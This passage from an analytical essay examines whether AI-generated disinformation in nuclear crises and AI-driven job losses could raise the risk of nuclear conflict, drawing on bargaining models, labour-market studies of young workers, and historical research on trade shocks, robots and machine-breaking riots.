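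A fake could also matter without fooling anyone in government, by making it more politically damaging for a leader to back down. In the invented border crisis, the analysts' doubts about the video kept the prime minister's own beliefs roughly accurate, but voters still believed it and nationalists still wanted retaliation. Most political fakes concern atrocities, insults and intentions, which have little bearing on who would win a war. They therefore seem more likely to make backing down politically damaging than to change a leader's estimate of p. Changing that estimate would take something like false satellite images of the enemy's bases.

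### Nuclear costs and small steps

An obvious objection is that nuclear war would be too destructive for false information or domestic pressure to matter. Suppose a war between A and B were certain to turn nuclear and would cause each side losses worth five times the value of the disputed territory. Fighting would then be worth −4.4 to A, which is far worse than surrendering the whole territory. Both sides would prefer any division of the territory to war. A would not fight even if it were certain to win, and its leader's private benefit would have to exceed 5.4 to cause a war. Neither propaganda about the army's strength nor bad unemployment figures could plausibly cause a war under these conditions.

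This reply is convincing when leaders are deciding whether to start an all-out nuclear war, but in a crisis they usually choose something smaller. The danger of nuclear war then restrains them only to the extent that they believe their action could lead to it. For example, suppose an air strike directly costs each side 0.02. If leaders think it has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the same nuclear war, that adds 0.05 to each side's expected cost, and the range is 0.14 wide. If they are sure they can contain the fighting, they leave out the nuclear cost and the range shrinks to 0.04, so a private benefit of 0.05 would be enough to cause the strike.

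Leaders should grow more cautious as the fighting spreads. If each thinks the next step has a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected loss rises above 0.5 for each side and the range becomes very wide again. The theory is thus a reason to expect many small clashes and few large ones. A clash will keep growing only if what leaders stand to lose by backing down rises faster than their fear of nuclear war, or if they fail to see how far they have gone.

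The restraint also fails if a leader believes that the enemy is about to attack. Dumbacher, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, raises the possibility that a deepfake could convince a leader of this, as the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* How sure the leader must be before striking first depends on how much damage the strike would prevent. If an enemy first strike would do 5 units of damage and striking first would reduce this only to 4, striking first makes sense only if the leader is more than 80 per cent certain of an attack. If striking first would reduce the damage to 2, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Missiles that an enemy cannot destroy on the ground therefore offer some protection against forgeries, because they allow a doubtful leader to wait.

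### Escalation without intent

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, James Johnson (2021), a scholar of nuclear strategy, explains how leaders can fail to see how far a conflict has gone. He starts from the Cold War image of escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn's version had 44 rungs, separated by psychological barriers that make leaders hesitate to climb higher. Escalation can be inadvertent when one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers significant. For example, a strike on a command centre might look like ordinary warfare to the attacker, but if the centre also controls nuclear forces, the defender may think the attacker has begun trying to disarm it.

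Johnson takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from the political scientist Barry Posen and asks how AI would affect them. Two are the security dilemma, in which a state's defensive measures frighten its rival, and offensive military doctrine. Johnson expects AI-guided conventional weapons to make both worse by threatening nuclear forces that states had thought were safe. Disinformation works mainly through the third cause, the fog of war, or the confusion of gathering and interpreting information during a conflict.

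The modern fog of war comes from too much information as well as too little. Leaders and analysts receive more material than they can examine, much of it unreliable or politically slanted, and they have less time to examine it. Johnson argues that they then fall back on mental shortcuts. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes and to look for faults in the rest. For example, a leader who expects treachery will examine a forged enemy order less closely than the enemy's denial that the order is real.

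Johnson suggests that during a crisis between two nuclear rivals, a third state or an armed group might spread false reports of a nuclear detonation, troop movements or missiles leaving their garrisons. A hostile state might also issue false evacuation orders, or discredit real ones, to cause panic. As a precedent for such panic, he cites the 2018 alert that warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, though it was sent by mistake rather than to deceive.

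Johnson also describes how a leader could misjudge public opinion. A populist who governs by social media may mistake the anger there for the mood of the country, even if much of it comes from fake accounts. The leader then makes threats to satisfy that imagined public, and the threats rule out options that were available before. Johnson calls this pressure "rhetorical entrapment". In terms of the bargaining model, the leader at first only imagines that backing down would be politically damaging, but it becomes damaging once the leader has made the threats.

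Public threats can also prevent wars. A rival who sees that a leader would find it hard to retreat may concede something. The danger comes when both leaders commit themselves to demands that cannot both be met. Governments can sometimes make it easier to back down by censoring calls for war, though this is harder for democracies. After an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, Beijing censored Chinese internet users who called for war with the Philippines.

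Johnson argues that public disorder puts leaders under pressure to respond forcefully to threats at home or abroad. Unrest over lost jobs might have the same effect, although his examples of causes are disinformation and cyberattacks. He also notes that unstable relations between civilians and the army can produce a more aggressive nuclear doctrine. His model connects existing theories of escalation, and he acknowledges that these information techniques had not yet been tested in a nuclear crisis.

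### Lin's argument and scenarios

Herb Lin's 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covers not only lies but also provocative content, distractions and statements that are true but misleading. Lin argues, in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), that synthetic material shapes early assessments, crisis briefings and political narratives, often more than traditional intelligence does. Testing this strong claim would require evidence from inside governments. Lin expects AI to add fabricated eyewitness accounts, false intelligence feeds and altered satellite data to the more familiar deepfakes.

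In his account, this material does harm even when analysts end up rejecting it, because they must take each plausible lead seriously until they have checked it. In a hypothetical example, a team can check 50 leads a day and receives 60, of which 6 matter, so on average it finds 5 of them. If forgers add 540 plausible leads a day and the team cannot tell them apart from real ones at first sight, it will find an average of one important lead every two days. The team might expose every fake it checks and still miss the enemy's real preparations, or real signs that the enemy is standing down.

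Lin describes three hypothetical scenarios: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). According to Drollette, AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear-armed states use to indicate their intentions.

The settings would test different parts of the theory. Domestic politics makes compromise over Taiwan hard. North Korea has reason to fear that a stronger enemy could destroy its small arsenal, so its leader might act on weaker evidence of an attack. A military exercise looks much like preparation for a real offensive, so honest reassurance is important but hard to believe. Scenarios like these can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is, because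 the writer chooses what happens at each step.

Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. If they are right, removing forgeries would solve only part of the problem, because accurate information can also overload decision-makers.

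### How governments might filter out the fakes

Leaders of nuclear-armed states have satellites, intercepted communications and agents to inform them about an enemy, so they do not depend on social media. Their experienced officials also expect rivals to lie. A public fake about missile movements is therefore less likely to convince them. Leaders can also telephone each other, though this helps more with some falsehoods than others. A call can help establish that a general never gave a particular order, but it is less useful against a false report of a planned attack, because a state planning one would deny it as firmly as an innocent state.

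Checks of this kind have worked under pressure. In November 1979, the North American air-defence command mistakenly sent out a recorded missile-attack scenario as a real warning, and American fighter aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites a diplomatic account from the time that says the command's own checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. No strategic nuclear unit raised its alert. The case is encouraging for the United States and Russia, but in South Asia six minutes would be most or all of the warning time.

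The checks work only if the sources are independent. The same article describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third recommends a response based on the briefing. An officer then sees three documents that agree, although all come from one invented event. Leaders can also bypass these checks. According to Dnes.bg, Dumbacher points out that President Trump views deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and she fears that misleading a US president for even a few minutes could be catastrophic.

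AI could also improve the filtering of false information. In the example of the overloaded team, suppose a tool discarded 90 per cent of the fakes without losing any real leads. The team would then face 114 leads a day and find between two and three of the six that matter. That is far more than one every two days, but only about half as many as it found before the fakes arrived. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the most important effect of AI on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining under uncertainty.

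*AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes two AI tools that address the problems in Fearon's model. AI inspectors could confirm selected facts about a state's weapons without revealing its other secrets, which would reduce private information. AI arbiters that both sides trust to enforce a treaty would make promises more credible. But according to the essay, the dangers of rapid AI progress will probably arrive before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use. Current AI tools can also introduce errors. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) cites a CNN report that an analyst's AI-generated assessment of a Chinese ship led the US military to prepare to intercept the ship by force.

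Another reason for doubt is that leaders may care more about physical damage than about content. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that the target, the destruction and the casualties drive escalation, whether or not a weapon uses AI. The study concerns military systems, but if leaders respond to disinformation in the same way, a video unaccompanied by real deaths or damage would cause little escalation. In the invented crisis, eleven soldiers had died before the video appeared. A fake would then be most dangerous when it changed what people thought a real attack meant.

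## Labour-market data and political reaction to AI so far

The first step of the jobs route is widespread displacement of workers. By late 2026, researchers had found no sign of this in the American economy as a whole. They had found an unusual fall in employment among young people in office jobs that AI could do, but disagreed about how much of it AI had caused.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

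The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age in the most exposed two fifths of occupations with those in the rest.

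Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the exposed group was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

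The 19 per cent figure is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A school-leaver who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens it by adding a worker to the less exposed group and leaving one fewer in the more exposed group. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent. Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing those they had.

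Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mostly as an aid. This suggests AI is at least partly responsible. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They describe their findings as early indicators, not proof of cause.

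Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The fall in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT appeared, which counts against AI as the cause because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot so quickly. In the NPR report carried by OPB (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work caused it.

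### Remote work as the cause

Working from home spread through many of the occupations most exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to remote work and their exposure to AI, where 1 would mean that both rankings were in the same order. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and janitors near the bottom. Firms whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people, because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance. In a study that measures only AI exposure, this effect of remote work could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

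Lambert and Schindler compared AI exposure and remote-work exposure as predictors of junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, an increase of two standard deviations in AI exposure predicted that the junior share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. An equal increase in remote-work exposure predicted a similar difference. When they included both in one model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a size they could not distinguish from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

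The estimates imply that remote work shifted about one in 20 new financial-analyst hires from junior to senior, relative to hires of carpenters. This changes who is hired but need not reduce the number of jobs. According to Fortune (2026), entry-level hiring in the four countries fell by 14 to 29 per cent, while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also control for remote work, and their gap persists. They count young employees, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires, using data that stop before the gap widened further in 2026. Remote work spread mostly in 2020 and 2021, so a gap that is still growing five years later is somewhat easier to explain with AI. AI probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has established how much.

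Remote work would have reduced junior hiring even without AI, so the cause of the decline matters to the argument that AI job losses could indirectly lead to nuclear conflict. It matters less to how graduates react, because they could be angry at AI even if they are wrong about the cause. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47 per cent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

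### Why unemployment can stay flat

Unemployment figures show much less disruption than the hiring data. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined an official US household survey for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. Including people who want a job but do not count as unemployed adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

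Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, reports that unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4 per cent in April 2025 to 9.3 per cent in August. New graduates start looking for work in summer, so the rise needs to be compared with earlier summers to avoid mistaking a seasonal pattern for a collapse. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that summer averages for recent graduates had been between 6.3 and 7.8 per cent since 2022.

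Unemployment in June 2026 was 5.7 per cent among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1 per cent among all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited by KERA News. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen clearly more among graduates, because they are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

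A hypothetical occupation shows how these measures can diverge. It has 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 are aged 22 to 25. Every year 3,000 of the young workers leave or turn 26, and employers normally replace them with 3,000 new ones. This year AI does some of the work, so employers hire only 2,400. Of the 600 people who would otherwise have been hired, 300 find other work, 150 go back to university and 150 look for a job without success.

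| Measure | Normal year | Year with less hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do | 60% | 60% |
| Workers dismissed because of AI | 0 | 0 |
| Young people hired | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 at year's end | 10,000 | 9,400 |
| All workers at year's end | 100,000 | 99,400 |
| Extra people unemployed | 0 | 150 |

Hiring has fallen by 20 per cent, youth employment by 6 per cent and total employment by only 0.6 per cent, although exposure has not changed and nobody has lost a job. The 150 unemployed may not appear in the occupation's unemployment rate, because the American survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, and some of the 150 have never had a job.

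Employment and unemployment can also rise together. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the number of graduates working in occupations more exposed to AI increased, but their unemployment rate also rose by 0.55 percentage points, because more of them lost or left jobs while others found them. Employment fell instead among young workers without a degree, which conflicts with the common view that AI mainly threatens graduates.

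Fairlie and Wu's result does not rule out a modest effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the household survey is too imprecise to track small groups such as young workers in exposed jobs. The result is still good evidence against a sudden wave of graduate unemployment by the summer of 2026. The difference between unemployment and worse work matters politically, because a graduate who settles for a worse job may be disappointed for years but still has an income and a daily routine.

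### Forecasts of rapid job loss

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts forecasters into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of office work over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades, because AI makes unpredictable errors and firms reorganise slowly. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes, because higher productivity will make people richer and they will spend more on services from other people.

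Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known alarming forecast. He thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and doubts that new jobs will fully replace those lost. Jacobs reports that in May 2025 Amodei also predicted American unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu warns that AI developers benefit from describing their products as transformative, because this encourages investment. This incentive is a reason to check Amodei's forecast carefully, but it does not make the forecast wrong.

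The unemployment forecast runs to 2030, so the rate of 4.1 per cent in June 2026 does not refute it. But nearly all of the predicted rise would have to happen in the remaining four years.

The speed of job losses and rehiring can matter more than the total number of jobs lost. Jacobs cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers, with a temporary effect. If 7 per cent lose their jobs evenly over ten years and each needs six months to find another, unemployment is only about 0.35 percentage points higher at any moment. If the same losses happen within two years and each worker needs two years to find a job, the increase reaches 7 points. Added to the June 2026 rate, that gives about 11 per cent, so even the modest Goldman Sachs total could push unemployment into Amodei's range.

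Alarmed and patient observers also interpret tests of AI systems differently. Tawil describes OpenAI's GDPVal benchmark, which consists of professional tasks that take a person about seven hours. On a subset of these tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a human's 83 per cent of the time. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that can take several days, and the best system matched human quality on only 4.17 per cent of them. A firm may need both kinds of work from the same employee. AI that succeeds at the shorter tasks would then reduce the number of people hired before the firm could do without them entirely. Both results date from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

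Employers' plans are less dramatic than Amodei's forecast. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms, conducted between June and August 2026. Among firms that need entry-level staff, 63 per cent expected AI to have no effect on hiring them over the next two years, 31 per cent expected it to reduce hiring and 5.5 per cent expected an increase. The managers were also more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers than to increase it, which weakens the hope that losing entry-level jobs will create more senior ones. The sample over-represents large firms, which were the most likely to expect cuts, and the figures do not show how many jobs each firm would cut.

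In an experiment, Rost and Stephany also asked some managers to imagine a lasting need for help with standardised entry-level tasks, and others a lasting need for help with entry-level tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. This suggests that firms could protect some junior jobs by changing what juniors do. But if AI does the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn, fewer people may acquire the judgement that employers say they still want.

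A recession could speed up AI's effect on hiring. Among German firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42 per cent expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with more mixed results. Struggling firms may be looking harder for savings, or their managers may prefer to give AI as the reason for cuts they would make anyway. In either case, economists would find it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of an ordinary downturn, as would voters deciding whom to blame.

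### Nuclear-armed states outside the United States

Much of this evidence concerns the United States. Britain is the only other nuclear-armed state in Lambert and Schindler's data, and researchers have found reduced hiring of young, exposed workers there too, according to a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Rost and Stephany cite a study of job advertisements in 110 economies, which found a relative decline in exposed occupations after ChatGPT but no significantly larger decline for junior posts. This combined result does not show which economies are in trouble.

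China had a serious youth employment problem before AI could have caused much of it. Official unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, when a weak property market and record numbers of graduates were already pushing the rate up. The government then stopped publishing the series and later replaced it with one that excludes students, so newer figures are not comparable with that peak. Graduate unemployment in China is therefore poor evidence that AI is displacing workers unless researchers can compare exposed and unexposed occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did.

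The Chinese state has more control over hiring than most governments because it owns many large employers and can press them to take on graduates. That could soften hardship for a time, but it would keep people in jobs the firms do not need. The state's aims also conflict, since it wants stable employment and, as Tawil notes, has taken steps to spread AI through Chinese industry.

In India, the jobs most exposed to AI are in the information-technology companies that write software and run back offices for foreign clients. These companies employ more than five million people, and a bank in New York or London could eliminate some of those jobs by automating work it now sends to Bengaluru. The industry employs only about one Indian worker in a hundred, so even a severe contraction would raise national unemployment very little. The political effect of job losses could be larger, because these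 jobs are concentrated in a few cities and have been a main route into the middle class for educated families.

War and emigration have left Russia short of workers, and official unemployment stayed below 3 per cent in 2024 and 2025. Software that does office work could therefore relieve a shortage instead of creating unemployment, though this would change if large numbers of soldiers came home to a weak economy. In Pakistan, much of the labour force works in farming or informal jobs, which are hard to automate with a language model. Pakistani freelancers who sell writing, design or programming abroad are more exposed, but their loss of foreign clients may not appear in official statistics. North Korea publishes no regular employment statistics.

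AI job loss may therefore add least to the risk of nuclear conflict where other sources of nuclear danger are strongest. India and Pakistan have the shortest missile flight times and have fought recently, but most of their workers have jobs that present-day AI cannot do. The United States has much more office work that AI could take over, but also more money to compensate people.

People who lose work to AI might also blame a country other than their neighbouring rival. HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, an opinion essay by the former counterintelligence agent Michael Varga, argues that people in other countries will see AI as an American technology and that hostile states will exploit this. If he is right, an Indian programmer who lost work to AI might resent the United States, but it is less clear why that would increase his support for a war with Pakistan.

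### Polls, politicians and violence

Many more people expect AI to take jobs than have lost one to it. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Fortune (2026), 81 per cent of Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, said AI would reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. In a Gallup survey of 1,500 young Americans, the share enthusiastic about AI fell from 36 to 27 per cent in a year. But people can be gloomy about a technology without protesting, changing how they vote, or even caring much about it.

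According to Tawil, Senator Bernie Sanders's office warned in a report that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years, and the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo has called mass unemployment caused by AI a potential crisis. US government policy, meanwhile, is to speed up the development and spread of AI, partly to stay ahead of China. Tawil recommends that governments design and test wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If wage insurance worked, it could interrupt the jobs route by keeping displacement from leading to hardship.

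In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of the research organisation RAND lists job displacement among the harms that, if serious enough, could lead to a violent backlash like those during some earlier technological revolutions. He mentions this only briefly, in a wider argument about resilience to AI accidents, and does not estimate how likely it is.

HSToday reports that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. He carried a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. Days later someone fired shots at Altman's home.

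Varga presents the petrol-bomb attack as a warning of what unemployed graduates might do. He argues that people turn to violence less because they are poor than because their lives fall short of what they could reasonably expect, and an indebted graduate without a career fits that description. But the document the attacker carried opposed AI and predicted human extinction. Varga's account doesn't show that the attacker had lost a job or failed to find one, and the frustrated 23-year-old in the essay's opening is hypothetical. Varga also developed a commercial system for detecting this kind of threat, so he has an interest in people taking it seriously. He acknowledges that most anti-AI activism is lawful.

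The essay also says that employers disclosed more than 27,000 job cuts linked to AI in the first quarter of 2026, 40 per cent more than a year earlier. American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people every month, so the disclosed cuts were a tiny part of turnover. The figure could be too low, because firms do not have to explain why they hire fewer people, or too high, if some firms cited AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern.

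None of this amounts to political instability in the United States. The attacks on one man's home were serious crimes, but they did not threaten the government's hold on power or stop institutions from working. The same would be true of isolated attacks on data centres. Mass unrest over AI would mean large, repeated disorder that the authorities struggled to contain.

Job loss would be only one possible explanation for a movement against AI. People also object to AI because they fear extinction, dislike surveillance, or do not want a data centre using their town's electricity and water. To show that job loss was driving the movement, researchers would need to find that its members had lost work more often than similar people who did not join, or that it grew fastest where employers had cut jobs exposed to AI.

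## Studies of earlier job losses and their political effects

AI has not yet put enough people out of work for researchers to measure the political consequences. They have studied what happened after people lost work to Chinese imports, industrial robots and, in the 1830s, threshing machines. Nearly all the modern studies measure how people voted. For job loss to lead to nuclear conflict, it would have to cause something more severe, such as mass unrest or the breakdown of a government. There is less evidence on those, and it is older.

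### How to isolate the effect of a job shock

If a town loses its factories and then votes for a radical party, the job losses may not have changed its vote. Its young people may have been leaving for years, which could have both hurt the factories and shifted the vote. A natural experiment deals with this problem by comparing places that lost different numbers of jobs for reasons unrelated to their politics.

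China's rise as a manufacturer provided one. Its share of world manufacturing exports grew from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, a boom that Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, attribute to reforms that made Chinese factories more productive. How much a Western town suffered depended mainly on what it already made. In their study of Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, calculated the shock to each region in this way:

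import shock = sum over all manufacturing industries of (the industry's share of the region's workers × growth in Chinese imports per British worker in that industry)

Suppose Chinese imports grow by €2,000 per worker in textiles and €4,000 per worker in electronics. A region with 10 per cent of its workers in textiles and 5 per cent in electronics receives a shock of €400 per worker. A region with 2 per cent in textiles and 1 per cent in electronics receives a shock of €80.

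The calculation could still be misleading if the government protected industries in places it cared about, because people there might also be happier with the government. Colantone and Stanig therefore used the growth in Chinese exports to the United States to predict the growth in Britain's imports from China. Local politics in Britain can hardly affect what Americans buy from China, so the predicted growth should reflect changes in China alone.

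This method measures only differences between places, so it would detect no effect if job losses made everyone in a country equally angry.

### Chinese imports and elections

Autor and colleagues studied American elections between 2000 and 2016. The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed area |
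|---|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points |
| Donations from left-wing donors | 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Donations from right-wing donors | 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
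| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |

Several of these estimates, including those for conservative Republicans and the presidential vote, are only marginally significant. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

Republicans became more likely to win seats in Congress even though their average share of the congressional vote hardly changed. This can happen if a party gains votes in close districts and loses them in safe ones, so a small change in opinion can have a large effect on who governs. For example, if the Republican share in three districts of equal size moves from 49, 60 and 35 per cent to 51, 58 and 34, the average falls slightly but the party wins two seats instead of one.

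Exposure to Chinese imports made counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and counties where white residents were a minority more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way increases the risk of a false positive. Che and colleagues found that Democrats gained congressional votes in the counties most exposed to Chinese imports. The direction of the effect therefore depends partly on whether researchers count votes or seats.

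The political effect also came late. The surge in imports was nearly over by 2008, but exposed districts did not become more likely to elect Republicans until 2010, when the conservative Tea Party movement brought many new members into Congress. Imports may have made these districts more receptive to a movement that began for other reasons. A study of the 2008 results would have shown no effect on which party won. The absence of a political upheaval in the first years of AI is therefore weak evidence that none will follow.

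Colantone and Stanig compared 167 regions of Britain and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the import shock raised the vote to leave the EU by almost 2 percentage points. The leave vote was 16 points higher in the Gwent Valleys, which were heavily hit, than in Cardiff, which was lightly hit. The import shock accounted for about 4.5 points of that gap, so most of it had other causes.

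Survey data from before the referendum suggest that people were reacting to the state of their region and not only to their own losses. Service workers, whose jobs did not compete with Chinese goods, responded about as strongly as other workers. Retired people were the exception. If people react to AI in the same way, many more could become angry than lose work.

### Robots and the radical right

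Robots are a closer parallel to AI because they replace workers directly. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) examined whether American counties that became more exposed to industrial robots between 2011 and 2015 swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They calculated exposure much as the trade studies did, from each area's mix of industries and the spread of robots through those industries nationally.

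Before adjustment, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots swung 1.3 points further to the Republicans than one at the 25th. Accounting for education, race, trade, existing unemployment and differences between states reduced the gap to about 0.4 points. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of about 0.9 points, which uses each area's industries in 1980 to rule out more recent local shocks. They also tried to predict American robot use from European robot use, but the strictest version of that test gave a result too imprecise to be informative.

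Frey, Berger and Chen calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US presidential election if exposure to robots had hardly increased beforehand. She would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the last by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Autor and colleagues calculate that she would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both claims can be true, because almost any influence could have decided an election this close. For the same reason, they are poor guides to how much automation changes a country's politics.

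Evidence from Europe covers a longer period. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig combined district election results with individual votes in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016, and found that exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. Individual exposure is difficult to measure because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van and appear unaffected. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), they therefore estimated which occupation each person would probably have had before automation. They combined how easily machines could do that work with how fast the country was adopting robots. The link with radical-right voting remained after they accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional values and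 globalisation.

The earlier paper also measured political attitudes. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, but also felt less able to influence politics. People who have lost faith in democracy may be less willing to defend it against someone who attacks it. But if they also think that nothing they do matters, they are less likely to join mass protests.

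### When job losses led to riots

During Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 14 per cent, and the incomes of weavers who had worked at home collapsed. Most workers could not vote, which left them to petition Parliament or break the machines. Some attacked the machines, and Frey and colleagues describe the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813 as one of many such attacks.

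Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether new technology caused the "Captain Swing" riots, in which English farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed machines from 1830. Threshing grain by hand had been the labourers' main winter work. Caprettini and Voth used old newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with threshing machines, and found that riots were about twice as common there as elsewhere. Farmers might have bought machines because their labourers were already troublesome, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil as a natural experiment. Heavy soil suited wheat, which the early machines threshed well, and parishes with more of it had more machines and more riots.

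The machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work nearby, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poorer. This is the clearest evidence that labour-saving technology can cause unrest as well as change how people vote. But the labourers had no unemployment insurance, and many were close to hunger when the machines arrived.

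The British state survived the Swing riots of 1830. The government sent troops, hanged 19 people and transported several hundred to Australia. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote in 1832. Serious unrest can therefore lead to concessions that make a country more stable.

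Modern workers can riot as well as vote, and cuts in public spending seem to affect how often they riot. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) studied 25 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They found that demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions all became more common when governments cut spending. Tax rises had much less effect. Because the study compares countries and years, it is weaker evidence of cause than the study of threshing machines, but it covers the outcomes that matter most to the jobs route.

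### The Great Depression and the end of German democracy

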